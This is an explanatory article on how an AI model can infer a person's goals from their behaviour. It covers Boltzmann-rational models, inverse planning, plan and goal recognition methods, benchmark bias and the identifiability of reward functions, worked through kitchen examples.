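# How far a human's goals can be inferred from behaviour, and what this means for AI assistants

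## What does it mean to infer a goal from behaviour?

Goal inference is the problem of using a person's behaviour to work out what they want. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. When someone pats their pockets at the front door, for example, whoever is with them starts looking for the keys. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have each modelled the problem mathematically. In artificial intelligence, the main use is assistance. A robot or program that can infer what someone is trying to do can help before anyone asks.

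Suppose an assistant of this kind is in a kitchen with a kettle on one counter and a coffee machine on the other. A person comes in who wants either tea or coffee, doesn't say which, and reaches for the kettle. The person probably wants tea, but to estimate how probable that is, the assistant has to make assumptions about the person.

Researchers run similar experiments. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), a person and a robot take turns cooking, one action each, and the robot has to infer from the person's actions which of 30 recipes they mean to make. *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) sets a similar problem for smart glasses, using AI models that take in both images and text. On multiple-choice questions, people scored 93% and the best model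 scored 84%. When the models had to come up with the goal themselves, they produced a relevant one only 55% of the time. Those figures date from October 2025, which is a long time ago for models of this kind. The difference between the two tests still matters because much of the theory assumes that the list of possible goals is already given.

### The parts of the problem

The usual vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of someone making a series of choices in a world that changes in response. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it as the common language of economists and machine-learning researchers, who came to the problem separately. A state, s, is how things are at a given moment, such as where the person is or whether the water is hot. An action, a, is something the person can do in that state,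 and it makes some next states more likely than others. A policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state, so π(a | s) is the chance that the person does a in state s.

A reward function, R, gives a number for how good each state or action is to the person. A goal is the simplest case, an end state the person wants, such as sitting down with a cup of tea. Filling a kettle is no pleasure in itself, so what counts in choosing is the value of an action, meaning its immediate reward plus whatever it leads to:

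Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

The planner, p, is everything that turns what the person wants into what they do, including habits, biases and slips of the hand. It maps the reward function R to the policy π, so π = p(R). The assistant has to infer R from actions, which are samples from π, without seeing p. To do this, it must assume how likely each action is given each possible goal, and that assumption is the behaviour model. The assistant needs one because different reward functions can account for the same policy, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, and researchers can recover the reward from the policy only by adding a model that links the two.

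### Bayes' rule and a person who sometimes slips

The behaviour model gives the probability of the actions if the person has a certain goal. The assistant needs it the other way round, and Bayes' rule does the turning. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it for goals like this, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

Pr(goal | actions, environment) ∝ Pr(actions | goal, environment) × Pr(goal | environment)

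The prior is how likely each goal was before the person acted. The behaviour model gives the probability that someone with that goal would act as the person did. The assistant multiplies the two for every goal on its list and scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Most researchers assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that better actions are more likely but none is impossible. They do so because if the behaviour model allowed only the best action for each goal, a single mistake would permanently reduce the true goal's probability to zero.

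Pr(a | s, goal) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′, and Q is an action's value to someone with that goal. The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 0 they act at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

In the kitchen example, suppose the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. Reaching for the kettle has value 1 to someone who wants tea and 0 to someone who wants coffee. Reaching for the coffee machine has the opposite values. If β = 2, someone who wants tea reaches for the kettle with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and someone who wants coffee does so with probability 1/(e² + 1), about 0.12. One reach for the kettle therefore raises the probability that the person wants tea from 0.5 to 0.88. If a second reach is independent of the first given the goal, it multiplies the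 odds of tea by e² again and raises the probability to 0.98.

Every input to that calculation is open to doubt. With β at 0.5, one reach puts the probability of tea at only 0.62. If the person has coffee nine mornings in ten, one reach at β = 2 puts it at 0.45, and a second raises it to 0.86. The reaches also may not be independent. Someone who picks up the kettle, puts it down to answer the phone and picks it up again has hardly supplied two pieces of evidence.

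*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) derives the exponential form, which can look arbitrary, from two assumptions. The first step of the derivation goes back to Luce's 1959 work on human choice. One assumption is that how many times likelier one action is than another depends only on the difference between their values, whatever other actions are available. The other is that better actions are always likelier. With three or more actions to choose from, only the exponential formula satisfies both.

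The weak point is the assumption that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone adds a second, identical kettle to the counter, the formula treats it as a separate option. A coffee drinker's chance of reaching for a kettle by mistake then rises from 0.12 to 0.21, and the probability that a person who reaches for a kettle wants tea falls from 0.88 to 0.81, although nothing about them has changed. Pitis accepts that the assumption fails for similar or redundant actions, and offers the derivation as guidance for designing artificial agents, so it isn't evidence about people.

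Economists use the same formula but interpret it differently. In dynamic discrete choice, the branch of economics that Rawat and Rust survey, the person chooses perfectly, but an outsider sees only some of their reasons. Under a particular assumption about how the hidden reasons vary, the outsider's prediction again follows the exponential rule. If a coffee drinker reaches for the kettle, for example, it may be a slip, or a guest may have asked for tea. The formula gives the same probability either way, but an assistant could help better if it knew which explanation was right.

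### Three research traditions

Three groups of researchers work on this inference, and they differ mainly in what they start from and what they hand back.

Plan recognition goes back at least to the 1980s. It starts from a list of possible goals and a sequence of observed actions. Early systems also needed a plan library, a stock of known ways to reach each goal, and matched the actions against it. Many newer ones instead generate plans from a model of the domain, which lists the possible actions and their effects. In *What's the Context?*, a survey from 2021, Masters and Vered distinguish goal recognition from plan recognition, which the literature often confuses. Goal recognition returns the most likely goal, usually with a probability for every goal on the list, while plan recognition also returns the steps. They also find that papers use the word "rational" inconsistently. Some mean that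 the person acts perfectly, others only that the person considers the time, effort or other resources a plan takes.

Inverse planning is a method from cognitive science for modelling how people infer goals from others' actions. It takes a model of the environment, a prior over goals and some observed actions, then inverts a model of planning to calculate the probability of each goal. Researchers compare these probabilities with people's own judgments. In Baker and colleagues' first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot, representing an alien, move through a small maze with three marked destinations. The animation paused part-way and they rated how likely each destination was. As the model predicted, participants rated a destination less likely when the dot went round a wall instead of taking a short cut to that destination through a gap, since a dot heading there would have taken the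 short cut.

The best version of the model, with β = 2 and some chance that the dot's goal changes, correlated with the ratings at 0.97. A crude rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards did almost as well, at 0.96. The rule fell clearly behind only on paths where the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. A version of the model that allowed a single fixed destination correlated at 0.82, and its best-fitting β dropped to 0.5 because it could treat detours only as noise. The dots followed scripted paths, so the experiment shows how people judge goals but cannot show how often those judgments are right about a real person.

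Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, which can express trade-offs that a list of end states cannot, such as wanting tea but not if it takes ten minutes. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a good policy. IRL, as described by Ng and Russell (2000) in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, starts from a description of how the environment works, together with either a policy or a record of demonstrations, and returns a reward function. Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour and used rules of thumb to choose one reward function. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir instead inferred a probability distribution over reward functions. They also modelled the demonstrator with the exponential rule, so their version of IRL is very similar to inverse planning.

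### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Copying behaviour is simpler than inferring the goal behind it. Imitation learning fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, without modelling why the person acted or judging whether the actions were any good. But an assistant often shouldn't have the same policy as the person it helps. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that learns from someone's morning routine that they want coffee. The robot should use this knowledge to get coffee for the person, rather than come to want coffee itself.

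People also fail to reach their goals, and an assistant that only imitates them will fail too. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents an observer that models a person as someone who plans only a limited number of steps ahead. In one puzzle, a player who wants a blue gem uses up the first key to get closer to it, without realising that the route needs two other keys. Copying these moves would leave an assistant stuck in the same place. The observer infers that the player wants the gem, and an assistant given this goal can fetch the keys. Children of 18 months similarly offer help to adults after watching the adults' plans fail.

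A learned reward function can also guide behaviour in situations that never came up in the demonstrations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell, who call the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs on each of two simulated four-legged ants. The ant that had learned by imitation failed completely, while the one with a learned reward function could develop a new crawling gait. The proof that such a reward carries over covers only environments where each action has one possible outcome and the reward depends on the state alone, and a kitchen doesn't quite meet those conditions. Still, the approach works at scale. Google Maps researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, capturing how travellers weigh traffic and distance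 against factors such as hills and scenery, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

Copying behaviour also has advantages. *Robots That Take Initiative* (Patel and Chernova, 2026) compares the two approaches for household robots. A robot that infers goals usually waits until the evidence points to one goal, and when there are many candidates, that can leave no time to help. If it uses the same prior for everyone, it cannot predict from the time of day that a particular person will want coffee at eight, or predict that they will add cream and sugar. A robot that has learned the person's routine can act on both, but it loses the link between the actions and their purpose. Patel and Chernova tested earlier state-of-the-art methods with a language model simulating a user who adapted to the robot. Those methods performed badly, in some cases creating more work than they saved, while a method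 that learns habits and anticipates goals remained effective.

### How the inference goes wrong

Sometimes the evidence fits several goals. Baker and colleagues mention a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs, which could be for a frittata or a soufflé. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that faces the same ambiguity once the pasta is in the pot, and asks whether the person wants red or white sauce. More observations don't always help. Suppose a person is making either tea or instant coffee, and we start by giving each a probability of 0.5. Reaching for the kettle is equally useful for both goals, and so equally likely under each, which means the probability of tea is still 0.5 after a hundred reaches.

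There are many more candidate goals when we consider reward functions instead of a short list. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a person who gave every state the same reward could behave in any way, so no observation rules that reward function out. Behaviour also doesn't determine the units of reward, but this is harmless. The ambiguity is harmful when two reward functions imply the same behaviour in the kitchen the assistant has watched but different behaviour in the next one, which can happen even if the person never makes a mistake.

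A wrong behaviour model can make an assistant confident in the wrong goal, whereas ambiguous evidence leaves it unsure. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on training AI from people's ratings, points out that the Boltzmann-rational model treats departures from the best action as uniform random noise and leaves out systematic bias. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses the model with the same reservation. Suppose the kettle now stands where a coffee drinker's coffee machine used to be, and the person still reaches for that spot every morning. After ten mornings, the assistant with β = 2 puts the chance that the person wants coffee at about two in a billion, and every further morning makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

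Finally, the person may act with the observer in mind. Masters and Vered describe the default as keyhole recognition, in which the person is unaware of the observer or unaffected by it. People who know they are being observed may try to make their purpose plain or to hide it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to do it. A good teacher makes a detour to show where the spare supplies are, and an observer that expects efficiency will misread the detour. To address this, they propose the assistance game, in which the human and the robot share a reward function that only the human knows.

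A person being watched can use the same mathematics to influence what an observer infers. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses it to choose the movements of animated characters so that a viewer who reasons by Bayes' rule will infer the intended story. The story doesn't have to be true, so a coffee drinker could lead an assistant to believe they want tea by reaching for the kettle twice.

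## How do goal recognition systems work, and what do they assume?

A goal recognition system compares what a person has done with what they would do if they were pursuing each goal on its list. The earliest systems looked up the expected behaviour in a plan library. Most newer systems work it out from a model of the domain, so they can cover plans that nobody thought of in advance.

### Plan libraries

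Kautz and Allen published a general theory of plan recognition in 1986. *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives a fuller version and a small example with a library of four plans. Hiking involves going to the woods, and hunting involves getting a gun and going to the woods. Robbing a bank involves getting a gun and going to the bank, while cashing a cheque involves only going to the bank.

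If someone gets a gun, logic alone doesn't reveal why, because the plan library records that hunters get guns, not that people who get guns are hunters. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, so every action must belong to one of its plans. The person must then be either hunting or robbing a bank. If they next go to the bank, they could still be a hunter cashing a cheque on the way. Kautz rules this out by also assuming that the observed actions belong to as few plans as possible. One robbery explains both actions, so the system concludes that the person is robbing the bank.

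This is a poor guess if hunters often run errands. If one gun owner in a thousand combines a hunting trip with a visit to the bank on a given morning, and one in a million robs it, the odds are a thousand to one in favour of the errand. The logical theory has no way to use such numbers, and Kautz concedes that being able to use them is a major strength of the probabilistic approach. Charniak and Goldman took that approach in 1993. According to the survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), they turned the plan library into Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events linked by conditional probabilities. Each network has a high-level plan at the top, with a prior probability, and the parts of the plan below it.

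Both versions require someone to list every way of reaching every goal. Kautz accepts this and restricts the theory to stereotyped behaviour. Even then, a system that relies on stored recipes can fail when actions depart slightly from the expected order. *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* (2022) gives an example from the computer game Minecraft, in which a player makes bread by harvesting wheat and then gathering it from the ground, three times. A recogniser called PANDA-Rec works from a hierarchy of tasks and requires the observed actions to match the start of a plan exactly. If the player harvests two lots of wheat before gathering any, PANDA-Rec finds no match and fails. The paper also compares PANDA-Rec with two other systems, and none of the three was best in every condition.

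People also pursue two goals at once. Someone making tea and toast will put the bread in while the kettle boils, and it isn't obvious how a system could work out that combined plan from separate recipes for tea and toast.

### Recognition by planning

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) describes a system that does not need a library of plans. It uses a list of possible goals and a model of the domain that gives each action's requirements, effects and cost. A planning program, which searches for a low-cost sequence of actions leading to a goal, is then used to identify the goals that fit the observed actions.

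The system keeps a goal if at least one of the lowest-cost plans for it contains the observed actions in the right order. Other actions can come in between, so the observer doesn't have to see every action. To check a goal, the system compares the lowest cost of any plan for it with the lowest cost of any plan for it that includes the observed actions in that order. If the two costs are equal, the system keeps the goal.

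In one example, someone is stacking six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The shortest plan for each word takes 14 actions. When the plan must include the actions already observed, "tray" still takes 14 but the other two words take more, so the system rejects them.

In a larger version with about 20 possible words, a tenth of the actions narrowed the candidates to ten on average, and the full set narrowed them to 1.2. The true goal was always among them, but this was guaranteed because Ramírez and Geffner had drawn every observed action from a perfect plan. A single wasted step can make the system reject the true goal. In a later example, a walker crosses a grid towards one of six destinations by a slightly roundabout path, and the 2009 method eliminates all six.

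A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a probability. For each goal G, the system now finds the cheapest plan that fits the observations O and the cheapest plan that does not. It gets both from an ordinary planning program by attaching a marker to each observed action. A marker switches on only if the action happens after the previous marker has come on. Asking for a plan that ends with the last marker on gives one that fits the observations, and asking for the last marker to be off gives one that doesn't. The system subtracts the second cost from the first:

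Δ = cost of the cheapest plan for G that fits O − cost of the cheapest plan for G that does not fit O

It then turns the difference into a likelihood:

Pr(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula applied to whole plans instead of single actions. It treats the person as choosing between two plans, the optimal one of each kind. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihoods with the priors.

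Suppose the assistant in the kitchen sees the person open a cupboard at the far end of the room, where the tea is. Making tea takes 10 steps using that cupboard, or 12 using a spare tin in the hall. Making coffee takes 11 steps, or 14 with a detour to the cupboard. β is 1, and the two goals are equally likely beforehand.

- For tea, Δ = 10 − 12 = −2, so the likelihood is 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88.
- For coffee, Δ = 14 − 11 = 3, so the likelihood is 1/(1 + e³), about 0.05.
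- The probability of tea is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

With the same costs, the probability of tea is 0.80 if β is 0.5. It is 0.67 if β is 1 but the person has coffee nine mornings in ten.

Ramírez and Geffner use an example to explain why they compare against plans that don't fit the observations, when the 2009 method asked only whether the observations raised the cost. A walker can move only vertically or horizontally and has three possible destinations, one straight ahead and the others ahead to the left and right. The walker's first step is forwards, which adds nothing to the cost of reaching any of the three, so the 2009 method can't separate them. But a walker going left or right could just as well have started with a sideways step, whereas doing so would have added two moves for one going straight ahead. At β = 1 and with equal priors, the destination straight ahead gets a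 probability of 0.47 and each of the others 0.27.

The method compares the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't. It doesn't account for how many such plans there are, which can distort the result. If a goal has four plans of equal cost and only one fits the observations, the method gives the observations a likelihood of one half, but a person choosing evenly among the four would produce them only a quarter of the time. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this. They argue that the approximation is reasonable when low-cost plans are much likelier than high-cost ones and, in addition, either the best plans of the two kinds differ in cost or there is only one of each. Many everyday tasks don't meet the second condition, because people can often do the steps in several orders at no extra cost.

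Their tests included a kitchen, where the system had to infer whether someone was preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner from only the objects the person took and the appliances they used. The plans were deliberately imperfect. Given a tenth of the plan, the system ranked the correct meal first or tied for first 88% of the time, and given half or more, it always did. Even with the full record, ties left an average of about 1.5 of the three meals in first place. A program that found optimal plans took between one and eight minutes per problem. A faster one that stopped at the first plan it found took about a second and identified the correct meal just as often. But the faster program did much worse on the blocks, where it never identified the correct word from a tenth of the actions.

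### Landmarks

The cost-difference method has to solve two planning problems for every goal, so 20 goals mean 40 problems. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi introduced a quicker method in 2017 that uses landmarks. A landmark is something that anyone pursuing a goal must do at some point, whichever plan they follow. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, use the method as a yardstick for language models and give its scoring rule as:

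score(G, O) = number of G's landmarks among the observed actions / total number of G's landmarks

The system picks the goal with the highest score, or several if they tie. Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, so in practice the system uses an approximation that assumes actions never undo the effects of earlier ones. It finds the landmarks once, before the person starts, and afterwards only has to count those the person has reached.

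Suppose the only way to make tea is to fill the kettle, boil it, put a teabag in a cup and pour. Tea then has four landmarks. Filling a hot-water bottle has three: filling the kettle, boiling it and pouring the water into the bottle. When the person has filled and boiled the kettle, tea scores 2/4 and the hot-water bottle 2/3, so the system picks the hot-water bottle. Once the teabag is in the cup, tea scores 3/4 and the system switches to tea.

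Someone who wanted tea would have behaved the same way up to that point. The bottle scores higher under this rule only because it is a shorter job. A score of 2/3 isn't a probability of two thirds. The rule also ignores every action that isn't a landmark. If the kitchen had a microwave that could heat the water, boiling the kettle would no longer be a landmark for either goal, and seeing it would not raise either goal's score.

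Gusmão and colleagues tested the landmark method on four standard domains. With a tenth of the actions observed, the goals it picked included the true one 45% of the time. This rose to 69% with half the actions and 99% with all of them. Each problem took around three seconds. On blocks problems with about 20 possible words, the method found the true goal 44% of the time from a tenth of the actions. Ramírez and Geffner reported 100% for their exact version, but it picked six words on average, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method, and a list of six is much more likely to include the right answer.

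### How people read goals

Engineers judge a recogniser by whether it finds the hidden goal, but Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum judged their 2009 model by how closely it matched people's guesses about the goal. The model is closely related to the cost-difference method, which Ramírez and Geffner developed independently, but it scores each step the person takes rather than whole plans. It therefore needs a complete record of the person's behaviour and the value of every action in every state for every goal, and the table of these values soon becomes enormous. But unlike the cost-difference method, it can handle actions with uncertain outcomes.

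In the maze experiment with the moving dot, the model matched people's ratings best when it allowed for the dot's goal to change. People seem to allow for changes of mind when they watch someone.

Maze destinations are about the simplest goals there are. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder*, extended the model to social ones. A small agent in a maze wants to reach a flower or a tree. A large agent may want one of these for itself, or may want to help or hinder the small one. Ullman and colleagues define a helper by what it values:

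helper's reward = ρ × (expected reward of the other agent) − cost of the helper's own action

A positive ρ makes the agent a helper, and a negative one makes it a hinderer. Pushing someone along, moving a boulder out of their way and stepping aside can all count as help, because the definition doesn't specify a behaviour. To infer that the large agent is helping, the observer has to simultaneously work out what the small agent wants.

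Twenty adults watched 96 short clips and chose a goal for each agent. Some clips stopped while the evidence was still ambiguous. In one scenario, a large agent wanders over both a flower and a tree, and only later moves to block a small agent's path. The results favoured inverse planning over the rival explanation that people rely on simple visual cues, such as which way one agent pushes the other.

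However, the design helped the model in two ways. Ullman and colleagues chose the ranges for several of its parameters because they fitted the clips well. They also told participants that both agents knew the whole layout of the maze, but an observer can't count on real people knowing their surroundings that well.

### What the methods take for granted

Masters and Vered reviewed research on goal recognition from domain models and identified 20 common assumptions, many of them unstated. Where a paper doesn't specify an assumption, the simplest option usually applies. The table lists the defaults that matter most for an assistant, with an example of how each could fail in the kitchen.

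| Default assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The observer has a correct model of the domain | The kettle is broken, and the person boils water in a pan |
| The true goal is on the list | The person is descaling the kettle |
| The person tries to keep costs down | They wander about while talking on the phone |
| The person has the same model and costs as the observer | They don't know about the spare tin in the hall |
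| The person has one goal, which stays the same | They find there is no milk and switch to black coffee |
| The person ignores the observer | They hold up the teabag as a hint |
| The observed actions really happened | A camera mistakes the cocoa tin for the tea tin |
| Nothing changes except through the person's actions | Somebody else boils the kettle |

Some of these assumptions date from the start of the field. In 1991 Kautz limited his theory to people who are not trying to make their intentions clear, who follow correct plans and whom the observer understands completely. Thirty years later, Masters and Vered found that much the same conditions were still the default. Researchers had by then relaxed most of them one or two at a time, but none of the systems Masters and Vered tabulate relaxes them all.

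The shared-model assumption is that the observer and the person know the same things and that each action takes them the same effort. The observer can then ask, as Masters and Vered put it, "If I were performing those actions, what would I be trying to achieve?" In the worked example, the probability of 0.95 for tea depends on the person knowing where the coffee is. Someone new to the kitchen might sensibly open the far cupboard to look for coffee, but the assistant would count the trip as a three-step detour and take it as evidence for tea.

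Other gaps are hard to see because papers use terms imprecisely. Some papers use "noise" for observations of things that never happened, such as those caused by a sensor error, while others use it for real actions that were a poor way to reach the goal. A system built for the first kind may not handle the second, but someone choosing a system for a real kitchen could easily think it handles both. "Equal priors" can mean that the goals start out equally likely or that the system resets their probabilities to equal after each observation, and these two methods can give different answers.

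Researchers have paid the most attention to the behaviour assumption. Rosa, Honorio and colleagues (2026), in *Planning as Goal Recognition*, point to a 2021 extension by Masters and Sardiña that covers irrational agents, and Sequential Inverse Plan Search, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, allows for people who plan only a few steps ahead. Researchers have paid much less attention to changes of goal. Baker and colleagues first modelled them in 2005, but Masters and Vered found that the idea had not been widely adopted, even though it improved the match with human judgments. Deceptive agents exploit the assumption that the person ignores the observer, and research on deception usually pairs them with an unsuspecting observer who makes it.

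### What the standard tests measure

Most published accuracy figures come from a test set that Ramírez and Geffner created, or from later ones built in a similar way. Planning programs generate the observed actions in these test sets. Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues argue that this biases the tests (*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, 2026). The way a program searches affects which plans it tends to produce, and the old test sets don't measure whether a recogniser still finds the goal when someone reaches it by a different route.

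To find out, they used a program called SymK, which returns several plans for the same goal. They generated five plans for each problem in the old set, hid some of the actions and ran the landmark method on all five versions. In one blocks problem with half the actions hidden, the method identified the right tower in only one version out of five.

They then counted a goal as recognised only if the method got a minimum number of the five versions right, and raised that minimum step by step. The table shows precision, the share of the method's chosen goals that were correct under this rule.

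| Actions observed | At least 1 of 5 right | At least 3 of 5 right | All 5 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

When a goal recognition method observes only a few of a person's actions, its success depends heavily on which actions those are and which plan the person is following. The choice of plan hardly matters if the method observes every action. An assistant usually has to work from only a few actions, because help is most useful before the person has finished.

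The effect on published accuracy is less clear. Accuracy is the share of all the goals on the list that the method labels correctly, including wrong goals that it correctly leaves out, so scores can look high even when the answer is wrong. With 20 goals, a system that picks a single wrong one still labels 18 correctly and scores 90%. On the old test set, the landmark method had an accuracy of 85% with a tenth of the actions observed and 95% with half. On the new one, these figures rose to 89% and 98% when one correct version was enough, but fell to 76% and 91% when all five versions had to be right.

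Some of that drop comes from the stricter rule. A method that gets each version right 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 33% of the time, whichever program generated the plans. To isolate the bias, the researchers would have to apply the same rule to several plans from the older programs, and they don't report doing so. They also tested only one recogniser. The experiment gives good evidence that the landmark method is unreliable across different routes to the same goal, and weaker evidence that the old accuracy figures are inflated. SymK generated all the plans in the new test set, so the results don't show how well the method would work on people.

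## If people acted perfectly, would their behaviour reveal their goals?

Suppose an assistant's behaviour model describes a person exactly, and the assistant knows how the environment works and can watch the person indefinitely. If the person keeps returning to every state, the share of times they choose each action in each state approaches its true probability. The assistant then knows the person's whole policy and only has to infer the reward function from it.

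Even perfect behaviour doesn't contain enough information to determine a person's goals. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows why by counting. With five states and three possible actions in each, a reward function consists of 15 numbers. The policy gives three probabilities per state, but these add up to 1, so it supplies only two independent numbers per state, or 10 in total. That leaves five of the reward function's numbers free, one for each state.

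Some of this freedom is harmless, because different reward functions can express the same preferences in different numbers. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same best choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in any environment. They also put the person who values every state equally in this category. That person might behave exactly like someone with strong preferences, so a method guaranteed to recognise indifference would wrongly classify the person with strong preferences as indifferent.

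Their other category, experimental unidentifiability, is the harmful kind. It occurs when reward functions that express different preferences fit the same behaviour in the environment the observer has watched.

### Two people who behave alike

In a simple example, a kitchen has three states: the doorway, the kettle and the table. From the doorway, a person can go straight to the table, or go to the kettle first and carry a cup of tea to the table. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 (γ = 0.9), and nothing more happens once the person sits down at the table. Here are the rewards for two people.

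| Move | Tea drinker | Kettle enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway to kettle | 0 | 9 |
| Kettle to table | 10 | 0 |
| Doorway to table | 5 | 5 |

The tea drinker cares about sitting down with tea, so going by way of the kettle is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The kettle enthusiast likes making tea but doesn't care about drinking it, so for them the same route is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Going straight to the table is worth 5 to both.

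The two people therefore make the same choices. Both always go to the kettle if they act perfectly, and 88% of the time if they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5. Watching them for years wouldn't reveal which person has which goal. But an assistant that brings tea to the table pleases the first person and takes away the part the second one enjoys.

The second set of rewards comes from the first by potential shaping, which adds a term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

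R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential, Φ, can be any number for each state. Here it is 10 at the kettle and 0 elsewhere, so arriving at the kettle adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward and leaving subtracts 10. The subtraction comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the two cancel. In general, shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), so it can't change which action is better or by how much. The potential has one free number per state, the same number that remained undetermined in the counting argument.

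### Why perfect people reveal less

How much ambiguity remains depends on the behaviour model. Skalse and Abate (2024) work this out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for the three models that most research uses: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy behaviour. In the last of these, which Cao and colleagues call entropy-regularised behaviour, the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random.

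The second and third models are easy to confuse because both use the exponential formula. A Boltzmann-rational person may make a mistake now, but values each action as if they would act perfectly afterwards. A maximum-causal-entropy person takes their own later randomness into account. Skalse and Abate illustrate the third model with a choice of trains. One route is direct, and another is slightly faster, but only if the traveller makes every connection. Someone who expects to make occasional mistakes has a reason to take the direct route.

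| Behaviour model | Reward functions that fit the same policy | What they agree on in that environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | All those that make the same actions best in every state | The best policies, but usually not the order of the rest |
| Boltzmann-rational | Those that differ by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes | The order of all policies, from best to worst |
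| Maximum causal entropy | The same as for Boltzmann-rational | The order of all policies, from best to worst |

A person who acts perfectly reveals less than one who makes mistakes of a known kind. Someone who always reaches for the kettle might prefer tea to coffee by 0.01 or by 100. If they are Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and reach for the kettle 88% of the time, the assistant can infer from their mistakes that the gap is about 1. This only works because the assistant knows β and that the mistakes follow the Boltzmann formula. If it doesn't know β, it can still rank the policies but can't tell the size of the gap.

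How a person ranks the other policies matters when the assistant can't carry out the best one. A robot that isn't strong enough to lift the kettle needs to know whether the person would rather have juice or nothing, and a person who acts perfectly may never show this.

The first row of the table also assumes that a person with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. Without this assumption, someone who always drinks Earl Grey may like it best, or may like two teas equally and always choose the same one out of habit. If the assistant wrongly settles on the second explanation, it will sometimes serve the wrong tea, even in the same kitchen. This problem doesn't arise with Boltzmann-rational people, because they choose equally good options equally often.

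Apart from ties, Skalse and Abate's result is reassuring when the environment stays the same. The assistant can pick any reward function that fits the person's behaviour, work out the best policy for it, and be sure that this policy is also best for the person. But helping someone usually changes their environment. Once a robot can bring tea, for example, a person can get it without going near the kettle, so the assistant needs to know whether they wanted the tea or wanted to be near the kettle.

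### Carrying the reward to a new environment

If the two people are in more of a hurry one morning, γ might fall from 0.9 to 0.4. Going by way of the kettle is then worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the tea drinker, who instead goes straight to the table, which is worth 5. The kettle route is still worth 9 to the kettle enthusiast. An assistant that had chosen the wrong reward function would now recommend the wrong route.

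A much smaller change in γ can be enough. If the potential at the kettle is −1,000 instead of 10, going to the kettle has a reward of −900, and going from there to the table has a reward of 1,010. At γ = 0.9 the route is still worth 9. At γ = 0.89 it is worth −1.1, while its true value to the tea drinker is 8.9. The assistant would keep the person away from the kettle because it had misjudged their patience, γ, by 0.01.

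A different problem arises when the effects of actions change. Skalse and Abate describe a walker on a slippery grid who tries to step right and lands, with equal probability, one square to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other three directions work the same way. Suppose the walker gets 1 for landing anywhere to the right, −1 for landing anywhere to the left and 0 for landing straight up or down. Trying to step right then always earns 1.

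Suppose instead that landing directly to the right is worth −1 and landing on either diagonal to the right is worth 2, with the signs reversed on the left. The average for trying to step right is (−1 + 2 + 2)/3, which is still 1. The averages for the other directions don't change either, so the walker behaves identically. When the ground dries and every step goes where the walker intends, the walker would go right under the first reward function and left under the second.

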